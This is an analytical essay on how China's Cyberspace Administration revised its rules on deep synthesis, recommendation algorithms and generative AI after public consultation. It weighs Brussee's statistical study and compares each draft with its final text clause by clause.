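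The State Council regulations changed more than the documents the CAC could issue itself. Departmental rules and normative documents changed by similar amounts, even though the law generally requires consultation on departmental rules, while the CAC mostly consults on normative documents by choice. The legal duty to consult does not seem to make the CAC revise a draft more heavily.

Overall, whether a topic was contentious made no clear difference to how much the rules changed. Among the contentious topics, however, Brussee noticed that rules on online content, where people are objecting to the state, changed little, while rules on personal data, where disputes are mostly between users and companies, changed much more.

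Novelty made no clear difference either. The generative AI measures were the second most heavily amended document in the set, but drafts on other new subjects did not generally change a lot. Brussee adds that the generative AI measures may not have been so new, since they built on mechanisms from the two earlier AI rules.

### How strong is the evidence?

#### Chance and one missing rule

The correlations are weak. The number of issuers accounts for about 14% of the variation in cosine similarity and 6% of the variation in Jaccard similarity. With 25 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and neither does. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the −0.38 for cosine similarity about 6% of the time, and one at least as strong as the −0.25 for Jaccard similarity about 23% of the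 time. The test is only a rough guide, because the 25 pairs are all that Brussee could find rather than a random sample, but it shows that so few pairs can't establish much.

The pattern looks much stronger in the article's chart, which leaves out the Cybersecurity Review Measures, a rule that had 13 signatures but barely changed. Brussee's explanation, that the rule was too close to national security, is plausible. It would mean that a strong preference among top leaders can outweigh any number of agencies. But Brussee proposed it after seeing the data, to explain one case that didn't fit the pattern.

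Removing the Cybersecurity Review Measures also gives the generative AI measures more weight. The generative AI measures have the second-highest number of issuers and are the second most heavily changed text, so they then sit at the far end of the chart, where a single point can tilt the line a good deal. The study set out to explain why the generative AI measures changed so much, so they should not also be a main piece of evidence for the explanation.

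#### What the number of issuers means

The issuer counts for the two State Council regulations are assumptions. These regulations have no co-issuing agencies to count, so Brussee gave each a value of five to reflect the involvement of several departments. Three or eight would also be reasonable, and the choice affects the correlation because both regulations changed a lot. State Council regulations also go through an additional review at the Ministry of Justice, which could explain the changes without any bargaining between agencies.

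The direction of cause is also uncertain, because Brussee counts the agencies that signed the final text, after all the changes. Another ministry may have demanded a change and then signed. Or the CAC may have chosen for its own reasons to add a clause that touched on the ministry's work, and then needed its signature.

The law makes the second possibility quite realistic. Under Article 9 of the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017), a rule is void if one department issues it alone on a matter it shares with another. The number of signatures therefore depends partly on the subject. A rule that affects schools, hospitals and factories needs more signatures than one about news websites, and it probably also has more practical problems for commenters to point out.

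Agencies that appear only on the final text would be a better sign of bargaining than the total number of signatures.

#### What the hand ratings can hide

The link with policy preference has a different weakness. Only one topic, consumer protection, is rated "low", so the 0.53 median describes only rules on that topic. Those rules also differ from content rules. Brussee notes that they involve complicated interests of businesses and citizens and that the CAC's practice in this field is less mature. Either difference could lead to more rewriting, even if the CAC held strong views on consumer protection.

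The result on contention is weaker still. The CAC keeps the comments secret, so Brussee had to guess which subjects people would find contentious from known controversies, such as data leaks, deepfakes and deleted articles. The ratings also overlap with policy preference. Online content, the topic with the most documents, is rated contentious, but its rules barely change between draft and final, which may hide a real effect of contention in the other topics. It would be fairer to compare topics with the same policy preference, such as AI and data exports, but there are too few rules on either for much confidence.

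The study therefore does not contradict Kornreich's work on the 2008 health care reform, which found that the government was more likely to revise a provision when more commenters wanted it changed. Kornreich could count the requests for each revision, whereas Brussee had only a "high" or "low" rating for a whole topic.

#### What researchers can do with published comments

Recent work on the United States shows how much is lost through the secrecy. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026. They used language models to split rules into individual provisions and comments into individual claims, then matched the claims to the relevant provisions.

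The researchers used this method to look for commenters' words in the final rules. Of the comments matched to provisions that an agency modified, the agency adopted the wording of 11% and responded to the substance of another 12% in its own words. For provisions new in the final rule, the figures were 26% and 32%.

Linking a particular request to a particular clause does not prove influence, but it is much better evidence than a similarity score. Brussee's 25 pairs of drafts and final texts show roughly how much each text changed, but not who asked for the changes.

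### Balancing security and development

Brussee uses the results to build a theory of the "internal feedback mechanism", the process between a public comment and a rewritten clause. In this process, interests, habits, power relations and legal limits shape how officials read a comment and whether they turn it into new wording. On this theory, public input matters mainly on points that officials have not yet agreed among themselves.

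The main disagreement in internet policy is between security and development. The CAC usually puts security first, but the Party also wants China to be a technological power, and falling behind the United States can count as a security risk. A company can therefore argue for a looser rule without questioning the Party's priorities. Brussee explains the rewriting of the generative AI measures this way. Consultation exposes the tension and helps officials adjust the balance, but security remains the priority.

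In 2022 the CAC issued measures that required companies to undergo security assessments before sending certain data abroad. Local CAC offices could not cope with the work, and in the first year or two the CAC approved only a handful of exports. In 2024 new provisions reversed many of the constraints. Brussee argues that the CAC would have benefited from taking companies' concerns more seriously, since even an agency with firm goals needs to know whether a rule is workable.

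The theory fits these cases, but it is hard to disprove because it can explain either outcome. If a draft changes a lot, consultation has adjusted the balance, and if it doesn't, the leadership's preferences were too strong. The theory would be in doubt if the CAC gave up an important security aim because of public objections, with no gain for development or for another agency, or if drafts kept changing heavily on subjects where all the agencies had already agreed. The second condition is difficult to test because outsiders rarely know what the agencies had agreed.

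Brussee says that the study has too few pairs to establish the direction or strength of any causal relationship, and that the factors influence one another. The study's stated purpose is to develop a theory about the factors at work. Brussee adds that the conclusions about public comments do not extend to closed-door consultation, which may have more effect.

Brussee goes further, concluding that the CAC makes substantial changes only when they advance its own agenda. Comparing texts cannot establish motives, and a change that helps the CAC may also be what commenters badly wanted.

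Brussee found no sign that consultation had become more meaningful since 2019, when the CAC began to consult systematically, and expects the Party's growing emphasis on national security to leave less room for change in some fields. Officials complain that they receive few useful comments, but people who see no result may stop writing, which would give officials even less reason to read what arrives. Brussee advises the CAC to allow more time for comments, publicise drafts better, explain afterwards how it used the comments, and ask for views on parts of a rule before the whole draft is ready.

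## The deep synthesis provisions of 2022

The deep synthesis provisions cover media that algorithms generate or alter. They are among the AI rules that Brussee found to change more than most. Comparing the draft and final text clause by clause shows which duties grew, which shrank and who had a reason to want the changes.

The CAC published the draft under its own name on 28 January 2022. Comments were due by 28 February, according to *China's Draft Legislation on Deep Synthesis Technologies*, a briefing from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, and the comment period included the week-long Spring Festival holiday. The CAC adopted the final text on 3 November, and its director signed it on 25 November with the ministers of industry and information technology and of public security. The CAC posted the text on its website on 11 December, 286 days after the comment deadline, and it took effect on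 10 January 2023. The gap between deadline and publication was more than four times as long as for the generative AI measures, so the agencies had far more time to bargain, although no public record shows how they used it.

### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

Chinese officials at first worried about deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with deep learning. In February 2019, a video in which an internet user had put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television series went viral. Two months later, lawmakers proposed that the new civil code ban faking someone's likeness. That August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the rule to these events. The CAC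 and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video later that year, and a CAC official explaining them in December 2019 still used the term "deepfakes".

The technology company Tencent had a commercial interest in AI-generated media because it owns the messaging app WeChat, streaming platforms, a film studio and many games. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report that called it "amateur and unscientific" to use "deepfake" for all AI-generated content, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The report acknowledged risks such as fraud and election interference but urged governments not to rush into regulation. State media had never used the term before. The CAC's draft of January 2022 used it throughout, and its articles did not mention deepfakes.

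Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, concluded that Tencent "managed to introduce and popularize" the term. The 2024 paper is more cautious and calls it a mystery how the term entered the drafting, because Tencent's government-relations staff may have pressed for it or regulators may have picked up a word already in circulation. There is good evidence that the word came from Tencent, because it is unusual and the report came 20 months before the draft, but much weaker evidence that Tencent asked officials to adopt it. The Party's Central Committee was still using the word "deepfakes" when it called for rules in December 2020, seven months after the report.

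The new name may have worked against Tencent. To show how useful the technology could be, Tencent's report covered many things that aren't deepfakes, such as AI-written text and image enhancement. The rule covers them too. Sheehan thinks the report may have contributed to that, but acknowledges that regulators may have planned a wide scope anyway.

The CAC's explanation of the draft supports the second possibility. It appears, only in Chinese, at the end of *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. The CAC presents the draft as a refinement of earlier rules on "generative and synthetic" algorithms and on audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. The draft defines deep synthesis in the same terms, so the CAC could have arrived at the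 wide scope without Tencent, even if it took the name from Tencent's report.

Other companies also had early access. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content, which held workshops with leading platform companies. In January 2020 the committee asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send recommendations. According to the CAC's explanation, which doesn't give names, the drafters also visited companies, research institutes and universities and held seminars with technical and legal experts.

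Comparing the draft with the final text cannot reveal this influence. "Deep synthesis" is in the title of both versions, so the wording with the clearest link to a company counts as unchanged. A company that gets what it wants before the draft is published has no reason to ask for amendments afterwards. Companies can therefore have a large influence on a rule that barely changes after consultation.

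### What changed after the comment period

Both versions have 25 articles. The table compares the Chinese draft with the official Chinese text of the final rule. "Supplier" means a company or person that provides technical support to a deep synthesis service without offering the service itself.

| Subject | Draft, January 2022 | Final, November 2022 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Organisations, including suppliers | Organisations and individuals; suppliers are a separate group with fewer duties | Wider for individuals, looser for suppliers |
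| Technologies listed | For ordinary images, only editing | Adds image generation, digital simulation and digital characters | Wider |
| "Correct political direction" | Binds providers and users | Binds those who provide services | Looser for users |
| Banned content and uses | Names subversion, pornography, privacy and likeness rights, among others | Refers to existing laws; adds harm to the "nation's image" and fake news | Recast |
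| Internal systems | Include protection of minors and staff training | Drop both; add ethics review, fraud prevention and emergency response | Added and cut |
| Real-identity checks | "According to law" | Same duty, with four accepted methods | Clearer |
| Illegal content | Act against the content and the user | Also keep records and report to the authorities | Tighter |
| Training data | Lawful, proper and secure handling | Security, plus the rules on personal data | Shorter |
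| Consent to edit faces and voices | For "significant" editing functions | For any editing function | Tighter |
| Security assessment of tools | For editing tools; company does it itself | For generating tools too; company may hire a professional body | Wider, but more flexible |
| Technical marks | Must make content traceable | Must be added | Looser |
| Visible labels | On all listed types of content, mostly in set places | Only where the public might be confused, in a "reasonable" place | Looser |
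| Unlabelled content | Provider must stop distributing it | No such duty | Cut |
| Removing labels | Not mentioned | Banned for everyone | Added |
| App stores | Check apps; refuse, suspend or remove them | Also covers other distribution platforms; adds routine management and emergency response | Tighter |
| Filing of algorithms | Providers, within ten working days | Providers able to sway or mobilise the public, and suppliers | Narrower on paper |
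| Supervision | CAC offices | CAC, telecoms and police authorities, with power to order suspensions | Tighter |
| Penalties | Fines where no other law sets a penalty | Only the penalties in existing laws | Cut |

#### Suppliers and scope

Suppliers gained most from the redrafting. Under the draft, a firm that sold a face-generation model to a video app would have counted as a provider. It would have had to check the identity of people it might never deal with, review what they typed and handle their complaints. The final text leaves those duties, along with labelling, to the company that runs the app. The supplier must still secure its training data, review its algorithms, assess risky tools, prompt users to get consent, file its algorithms and cooperate with inspectors.

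Zhong Lun's *CAC Issues Landmark Rule to Rein in Deepfake Misuse* points out that the final definition of a supplier is loose enough to cover firms that give only limited technical help. The briefing also describes the supplier's filing duty as an extension of the earlier rule on recommendation algorithms. However, the draft had already imposed this duty on suppliers by calling them providers.

The final text limits filing to providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", but this may not be a real concession. The draft told providers to file under the recommendation-algorithm provisions, which already had the same threshold. The final text says only that suppliers should file "with reference to" the duty on providers. Han Kun Law Offices reads this as applying the threshold to both groups.

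The wider list of technologies also has a fairly obvious explanation outside the consultation. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022, after the draft came out. The draft's open-ended list might have covered them anyway, but the final text clearly does.

#### Labels

The rule requires providers to add an unobtrusive technical mark to everything their service generates or edits, and a visible label to certain kinds of content. The draft required a spoken notice or something similar for every synthetic voice, even that of a cartoon robot in a game. The final text requires a label only if the voice might mislead the public. The rule does not define when that is the case, and the provider will usually be the first to judge it.

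The final provisions dropped two other duties. The draft required providers to be able to trace marked content once it had spread, which is hard when people copy, crop or re-record it. It also required a provider who found unlabelled content to stop distributing it until someone added the label. The new ban on deleting, altering or hiding labels puts some of the responsibility on users instead. The list of content types survived almost intact, and it still determines what needs a visible label under the labelling measures of March 2025.

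#### Consent for editing faces and voices

The final text requires providers only to prompt users to inform the person they are editing and get that person's consent. The Chinese draft already divided the duties this way, but English summaries of it make it look as if the CAC later moved the duty to get consent from companies to users. The law firm blog Inside Privacy (2022) and Zhong Lun's briefing on the draft both list obtaining separate consent among the provider's obligations.

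The main change broadened the provision. The draft applied only to services with a "significant" editing function for faces or voices, while the final text applies to any such function. A photo filter that smooths skin might have escaped the draft but is now harder to exclude. The final text also dropped an exception for cases where other laws provide otherwise, but this probably matters little because Article 2 makes the same exception for the whole rule.

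#### Identity, data and security assessments

The draft and the final text both prohibit providers from letting unverified users publish anything. The final text adds that providers can verify users by mobile phone number, identity card number, an organisation's registration code or a national online identity service. This makes the duty easier to meet, since a provider can rely on a phone number.

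The final text drops the general duty to "ensure" that training data is handled lawfully and properly. Other laws already require this, so the cut changes little for companies. The expansion of the security assessment matters more. It now covers tools that generate faces, voices or sensitive objects and scenes as well as tools that edit them, and it includes anything that might affect the "nation's image". In return, companies may pay a professional body to do the assessment. Both versions have a separate assessment for new products that could sway public opinion.

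#### App stores and penalties

The draft covered only app stores. The final version added "other application distribution platforms", which Zhong Lun takes to include platforms for mini-programs, small apps that run inside a larger one. WeChat hosts many of these, so the addition gave Tencent extra work.

Where no higher law set a penalty, the draft would have let the CAC fine companies between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,600 to $16,000 at the time) for serious violations or for refusing to correct a violation. The final text instead refers to existing laws and calls for heavier penalties when the consequences are serious, so a breach that no other law punishes may not lead to a fine. But regulators gained the power to make a company suspend new user registrations, information updates or other services if they find a significant security risk. A large platform would probably fear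 a suspension much more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

### Which changes fit the two ministries

The clearest sign of bargaining is in the clauses on supervision. The draft made the CAC and its local offices the only supervisors and gave the CAC the power to interpret the rule. In the final text, the telecoms and police authorities supervise deep synthesis within their own fields, nationally and locally, and take part in inspections, and the clause on interpretation is gone. These are the kind of edits a ministry asks for before co-issuing another agency's rule, and a member of the public would have little reason to suggest them.

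Translation can make the industry ministry's gains look larger than they were. In the English version of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, providers report illegal content to the "telecommunications department". The Chinese text names the cyberspace authorities, so these reports go to the CAC's own system.

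Agencies that didn't sign the provisions also influenced the final text. Article 24, which had no counterpart in the draft, reminds companies in online publishing, culture and audiovisual programming that they must also follow the rules of the press, culture and broadcasting authorities. Counting signatures, as Brussee does, would miss these agencies.

Some additions, especially fraud prevention and the list of identity documents, match the police ministry's concerns. But the recommendation-algorithm provisions, signed four weeks before the deep synthesis draft came out, already required fraud prevention and banned fake news made by algorithms. The drafters may just have been aligning the two rules. They may also have been responding to the law against telecoms and online fraud that the legislature passed in September 2022, between the draft and the final text. The addition of ethics review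 may similarly reflect the joint guidance on ethics in science and technology that the Party and the State Council issued in March 2022.

Lighter duties for suppliers and fewer labels would suit the industry ministry, which promotes the technology sector, as well as Tencent and most other AI companies. The CAC may also have decided by itself that the draft was impractical. According to Sheehan, the ministries had a chance to comment before the draft was published and again after the public had commented. Outsiders cannot tell whether the ministries, the companies or the CAC brought about the changes, but most of the duties that shrank were costly for companies, while the state's powers grew.

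Individuals gained less from the consultation. The consent rule became stricter, which could reflect public anger about face-swapping, but the final text no longer mentions protection of minors, privacy or likeness rights. Sheehan's summary of the final rule still mentions "likeness rights", a phrase that appears only in the draft. The final text keeps a general ban on harming the "lawful rights and interests" of others, so the cut may have had little legal effect.

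### The recommendation-algorithm provisions

The CAC's earlier rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees, went through the same procedure. The CAC alone published the draft on 27 August 2021. Four agencies signed the final text on 31 December, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The fourth, the State Administration for Market Regulation, is China's competition authority and did not sign the deep synthesis provisions.

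The final text added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the competition authority most likely asked for it. The ban is better evidence of bargaining than the fraud clause in the deep synthesis rule, because it was a new duty and fell within the remit of the agency that had joined. It also fit the politics of the time, since the authority was campaigning against the large platforms.

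The recommendation rule's best-known clause protects workers whose schedules and pay are set by algorithms, which has no obvious connection with the CAC's usual concern about online content. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food-delivery apps, which drew partly on the work of Chinese sociologists and described couriers running red lights to meet the apps' deadlines. The article went viral. In July 2021 seven agencies, including the CAC, told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm", and the August draft of the rule included protections for workers. Advisers who had worked on the rule told Sheehan that these protections were added because of the article and the outcry that followed.

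One passage in Sheehan's paper treats the workers' clause as an addition to the final text, but the paper's chronology puts the protections in the August draft. If the chronology is right, the public influenced this rule almost a year before the CAC asked for comments. It did so through a magazine and social media, where the CAC's job includes monitoring public opinion. Couriers who pressed their case by striking fared worse, as police often detained strike leaders.

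## The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC wrote its next AI rule much faster. It published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Comments closed on 10 May. The final text appeared 64 days later, on 13 July, and took effect on 15 August. The three months from draft to final text was unusually quick, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023). Only one text in Brussee's set of 25 draft-final pairs changed more.

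The CAC decided even sooner than these dates suggest. The decree introducing the final text is dated 10 July, but it records that a CAC executive meeting adopted the measures on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment deadline.

### Why the CAC wanted another rule

The deep synthesis provisions already covered AI-written text and had been in force for only three months. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of ten specialists published in April 2023, Matt Sheehan pointed out that the provisions and the generative AI measures covered almost exactly the same applications. But officials had written the provisions with fake video and audio in mind, before tens of millions of people were using chatbots.

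Paul Triolo, another contributor, explained that chatbots were a new problem for Chinese censors, whose filters looked for forbidden words in searches and messages. A chatbot writes a new answer to each question almost instantly, so a list of words cannot catch everything. The CAC therefore wanted companies to build the political limits into the models.

The draft reused several tools from earlier rules, including a list of banned content, algorithm filing with the CAC, labels on images and video, and the security assessment, a review of a service's risks that the provider reports to the regulator. The main new requirements were that everything a model generated be "true and accurate" and that providers ensure the training data was truthful.

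### Why providers could not guarantee the outcome

Chinese internet regulation relies on a principle called primary entity responsibility, under which whoever produces, hosts or spreads content is responsible for it. The draft applied this principle to generative AI by treating the provider as the producer of everything its product generated. As Brussee explains, the CAC would have judged a provider by the outcome, not by the precautions it had taken.

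An online newspaper can comply with a rule that all output must be accurate, because an editor can read each article before publishing it. A chatbot writes its answers only when users ask questions, so an editor cannot read them first. If a chatbot answered ten million questions a day and got one in a thousand wrong, the company would break the rule 10,000 times a day, however careful it had been.

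Whether an output is true can also depend on how someone uses it. Brussee borrows an example from Jeremy Daum, founder of the translation site China Law Translate. A drawing of a dragon is fake in the sense that dragons do not exist, but it can be a true representation of folklore. If a user presents the same picture as a photograph of a real animal, it becomes false information. The provider cannot know how the picture will be used when the model draws it, so no filter could determine in advance whether it will be false.

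Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), lawyers at Han Kun Law Offices, described further technical obstacles in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Language models sometimes make confident false statements, known as hallucinations, and users can find ways to extract illegal content despite a provider's safeguards. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model that had generated such content so that it would not do so again. The lawyers doubted that companies could reliably identify where the content had come from or retrain the model to prevent it.

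The CAC might never have enforced the rule literally. Triolo expected it to serve mainly as a deterrent at first, and doubted that the regulators had the capacity to evaluate AI models. But a rule that every provider breaks lets officials choose whom to punish, and a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot would have had to consider that risk.

### What the experts expected

None of the ten specialists in the DigiChina forum clearly foresaw an overhaul. Most discussed how companies would cope with the draft's requirements. The legal scholar Rogier Creemers found the draft in a way unsurprising, because it banned similar content and held large providers liable, as CAC rules had for a decade.

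Two commentators allowed for changes to single clauses, though neither predicted that the CAC would rewrite the rule. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who was then on OpenAI's board, wondered whether the liability clause would "remain intact" through the comment and review process. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, discussed the burden of the accuracy clause "if enacted without revisions".

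Toner also asked whether later drafts might add provisions on research, an earlier stage of product development. The CAC did add a clause on research, but it was an exemption.

The CAC adopted its revised measures on 23 May 2023, but outsiders were also slow to learn this. A month later, on 23 June, Sun and Zeng (2023) wrote in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that it was now the CAC's turn to consider the comments and probably revise the text.

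### The draft and the final text compared

The table compares the draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Translation* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Measures | Interim Measures | Open to revision |
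| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other agencies | More agencies |
| Scope | Research, development and use of AI products to serve the public | Services to the public; exempts research and internal use | Looser |
| Truth of output | Must be true and accurate | "Effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability | Looser |
| Quality of training data | Provider must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Effective measures" to improve them | Looser |
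| Copyright in training data | Data may not contain infringing content | Provider may not infringe others' rights | Possibly looser |
| Liability for output | Producer of the generated content | Producer of "online information content" | Much the same |
| Users' real identity | Provider must require it | Not mentioned | Looser on paper |
| Forbidden output | Filter it; retrain within three months | Stop and remove it; retrain, with no deadline; report it | Mixed |
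| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service for illegal or unethical conduct | Choice of sanctions, for illegal conduct only; keep records and report | Mixed |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public | Services able to sway or mobilise the public | Narrower on paper |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Protects all users | Protects minors | Looser |
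| Foreign services | No separate clause | CAC can have them blocked | Tighter |
| Penalties | Own fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No fine of its own | Cut |
| Promoting AI | One article | Three articles | Added |

#### Research and internal use

Brussee cites the exemption for research and non-public services as a leading example of how the final text overturned core principles of the draft. The size of the change depends on how one reads the draft's second article. In the English version by Huang and colleagues, the draft covers the research, development and use of generative AI products, as well as services to the public. Toner thought it would be ambitious and unusual to bind researchers in this way, and noticed that the later articles referred only to providers. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese discussion paper on how China balances regulation and innovation,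 also describes the draft as covering everything from development to the finished service.

Sun and Zeng call the English translation misleading. They read the Chinese sentence as covering people who research, develop or use such products only if they also serve the public. The Chinese grammar supports this reading, and Duan and colleagues translate the sentence the same way. If they are right, the draft already excluded laboratories that never released their models, and the final text made that exclusion explicit.

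The draft did not make clear whether it exempted a company that had bought a chatbot for its own staff. The final text exempts internal use, which eased many companies' worries, according to Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*. However, the final text doesn't define "the public", so companies selling AI services to other companies had to rely on informal guidance. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a later comparison of the two texts, Sun and Zeng mention an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported both internal use and supply between companies.

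#### Truth, accuracy and training data

The move from guaranteeing a result to making an effort is clearest in these clauses. Providers no longer have to "ensure" that their training data is truthful, and the requirement that output be true and accurate is gone. They must instead take effective measures "based on the characteristics of the service type". A tool for writing fiction can therefore meet a different standard from one that answers medical questions.

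The draft also banned "false information". The final list of forbidden content bans "fake and harmful information", and only as an example of what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. The ban should no longer cover harmless mistakes or the dragon in Daum's example.

Some duties on training data survived with small edits. Laney Zhang reported in the Library of Congress' *China* that the CAC had removed the wording that made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources. But the final text requires providers to use data from lawful sources and extends this requirement to the foundation models they build on, so a start-up that adapts someone else's model must consider where that model came from.

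The copyright clause changed more subtly. Under the draft, a single pirated book in a training set would have been a violation. The final text forbids infringing the rights that others lawfully enjoy, which leaves open whether training on a copyrighted work is infringement. Duan, Cai and Zou had called that question highly controversial worldwide.

#### Liability for content

Brussee reads the final text as reducing the provider's responsibility to a duty to take "sufficient measures" against undesired content. This reading fits the clauses on accuracy better than those on political content. The phrase "effective measures" appears in the final text's provisions on discrimination, accuracy, training data and overuse by minors, but the ban on prohibited content has no such qualification.

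The final text also still treats providers as producers. As Sun and Zeng point out, it replaces the draft's new, undefined term with one from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content. Those rules describe a producer as someone who creates, copies or publishes content. This definition fits a chatbot company awkwardly, because the user's question prompts the answer. Sun and Zeng concluded that the scope of the duty remained unclear.

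Companies that offer their models through programming interfaces, which let other firms' software call the model, still count as providers. Toner had warned that this would make the original developer liable for its business customers' choices. The CAC had separated technical suppliers from the companies that run the service in the deep synthesis provisions, but it did not do so in the generative AI measures.

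#### Real-name checks

Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, treated the deletion of the identity clause as a major step for privacy, since users could now apparently remain anonymous. Duan, Cai and Jin were more cautious, suggesting that the CAC dropped the clause because people mostly use these services to chat rather than publish, and because a company that sells access through a programming interface may be unable to verify users. They added that identity checks might still apply under other rules. The deep synthesis provisions, for instance, still bar providers from letting unverified users publish.

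#### Retraining, assessments and penalties

The final text removes the three-month deadline but keeps retraining as one of the measures a provider must take. It also adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

The draft required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before serving the public, in effect treating every such service as able to sway public opinion. The final text limits the duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This probably still covers an open chatbot that discusses any subject, though it might exempt an image-sharpening tool. By 4 September 2023, less than a month after the measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to serve the public. Sun and Zeng note that some of them may have filed voluntarily to reduce later risks.

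The fine that was dropped from the draft was small for a large company. Both the draft and the final text allow regulators to suspend a service, but the final text no longer mentions terminating one. Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law still apply.

#### Promoting AI

The draft had one article supporting AI, which covered international cooperation and basic technologies such as algorithms. The final text has three. It gives development and security equal emphasis, provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision graded by type of service, and encourages shared computing resources, public platforms for training data and domestic chips. These provisions give companies no enforceable rights.

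The word "interim" in the new title has no direct legal effect on providers, but it indicates that officials expect to revise the rule as the technology develops.

### What stayed in place

The final measures kept the political limits and expanded them in places. Generated content must still uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not incite people to subvert the state, overturn the socialist system or split the country. The final text drops the draft's vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but it adds a ban on content that harms national security, the nation's image or social stability.

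The final text also lets the CAC ask other authorities to take technical measures against foreign companies that serve the public in mainland China. The draft covered these companies but did not include this power. Sun and Zeng connect this addition with Chinese users who accessed ChatGPT through accounts bought online, although OpenAI did not accept registrations from China.

The final measures added some protections for users and removed or narrowed others. Users can now ask to see, copy, correct or delete their personal information, and providers may not collect more of it than necessary. Providers must also publish time limits for answering complaints. But the ban on profiling is gone, and the ban on giving users' input to others now covers only illegal transfers.

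Jia and Wang count the protection against discrimination as a new burden on companies because they overlooked a clause in the draft with almost the same list of protected characteristics. The final text added only health to that list.

TC260 followed the softened clauses with detailed requirements for training data and model testing, so companies were not free to decide for themselves what counted as enough effort.

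### What people asked for in public

According to Brussee, Chinese experts published several critical articles on the draft and also submitted them to the CAC. Brussee's example is an article by Xu Xu and colleagues, published on 24 April 2023, two weeks into the comment period, whose title mentions "five suggestions" for improving the measures. Brussee does not list the suggestions but says the experts generally called for a softer approach that would protect technological development.

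Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars, whom they don't name, asked the CAC to require security assessments only for services that can actually influence public opinion or mobilise people, rather than for all services.

Three more scholars wrote in China Daily's *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023), two days before the deadline. They did not all want looser rules. Liu Feng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked for comprehensive standards, better tools for detecting fakes and an effective way to resolve disputes. Chen Zhi, of a research institute under the science ministry, doubted that officials could enforce the requirement that companies get people's consent before training models on their data. Kang Tianxiong, a law professor in Chongqing, argued that providers should not have to review the legality of what their models generate, and hoped the final text would lower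 the industry's costs.

The table matches the main requests and objections with the outcome.

| Request or objection | Who raised it in public | Outcome in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding true output is too onerous | Duan and colleagues | Accepted |
| Nobody can guarantee true training data | Duan and colleagues; companies and lawyers cited by Sun and Zeng | Accepted |
| Three-month retraining may be impossible | Duan and colleagues | Deadline removed, retraining kept |
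| Assess only services that can sway opinion | Seven scholars cited by Sun and Zeng | Accepted |
| Providers should not answer for all output | Duan and colleagues; Kang | Mostly refused |
| Consent for training data is hard to enforce | Chen | Refused: the clause is unchanged |
| Copyright in training data is unsettled | Duan and colleagues | Reworded, still unsettled |
| Lower the industry's costs | Kang | Partly: no fine, fewer assessments |
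| Set comprehensive standards, detect fakes | Liu | Not in the text |

The CAC relaxed requirements that companies could not technically meet but mostly kept its rules on who is responsible for the content. It also kept the consent requirement that Chen had objected to, which it had no power to waive because the requirement comes from the Personal Information Protection Law.

### Testing the four causes

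#### Public comments

The final text corresponds well to the published criticism. Xu Xu and colleagues, the *China Daily* scholars and the lawyers at Han Kun all published their views before the CAC adopted the measures. Duan, Cai and Jin credit public feedback for the revision, and Brussee writes that the CAC "quickly responded to these comments with a U-turn".

The evidence that the comments caused the changes is weaker than this suggests. Many people had raised the same complaints about accuracy, so the drafters could have heard them elsewhere. The narrower security assessment closely matches the seven scholars' proposal. But its threshold already appeared in the recommendation-algorithm provisions and in the title of the CAC's own assessment rules, which the draft cited, so the drafters only had to return to their usual wording.

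If the text that the CAC adopted on 23 May was the text it later published, officials also had only 13 days after the deadline to read the remaining comments, rewrite most of the rule and get it approved. They could have done so only by starting earlier, either reading comments as they arrived or working on objections they had already heard from other sources. The Han Kun critique is dated 11 May, one day after the deadline, so that version cannot have been a formal comment, but the firm or its clients may have sent the same points earlier.

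#### Private lobbying

Companies had a strong interest in the changes and probably several ways to ask for them. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii, CloudWalk and research institutes linked to the industry ministry among those whose input appears to have shaped the final text. They infer this from public statements and from the match between requests and changes. They do not document a meeting or a private submission.

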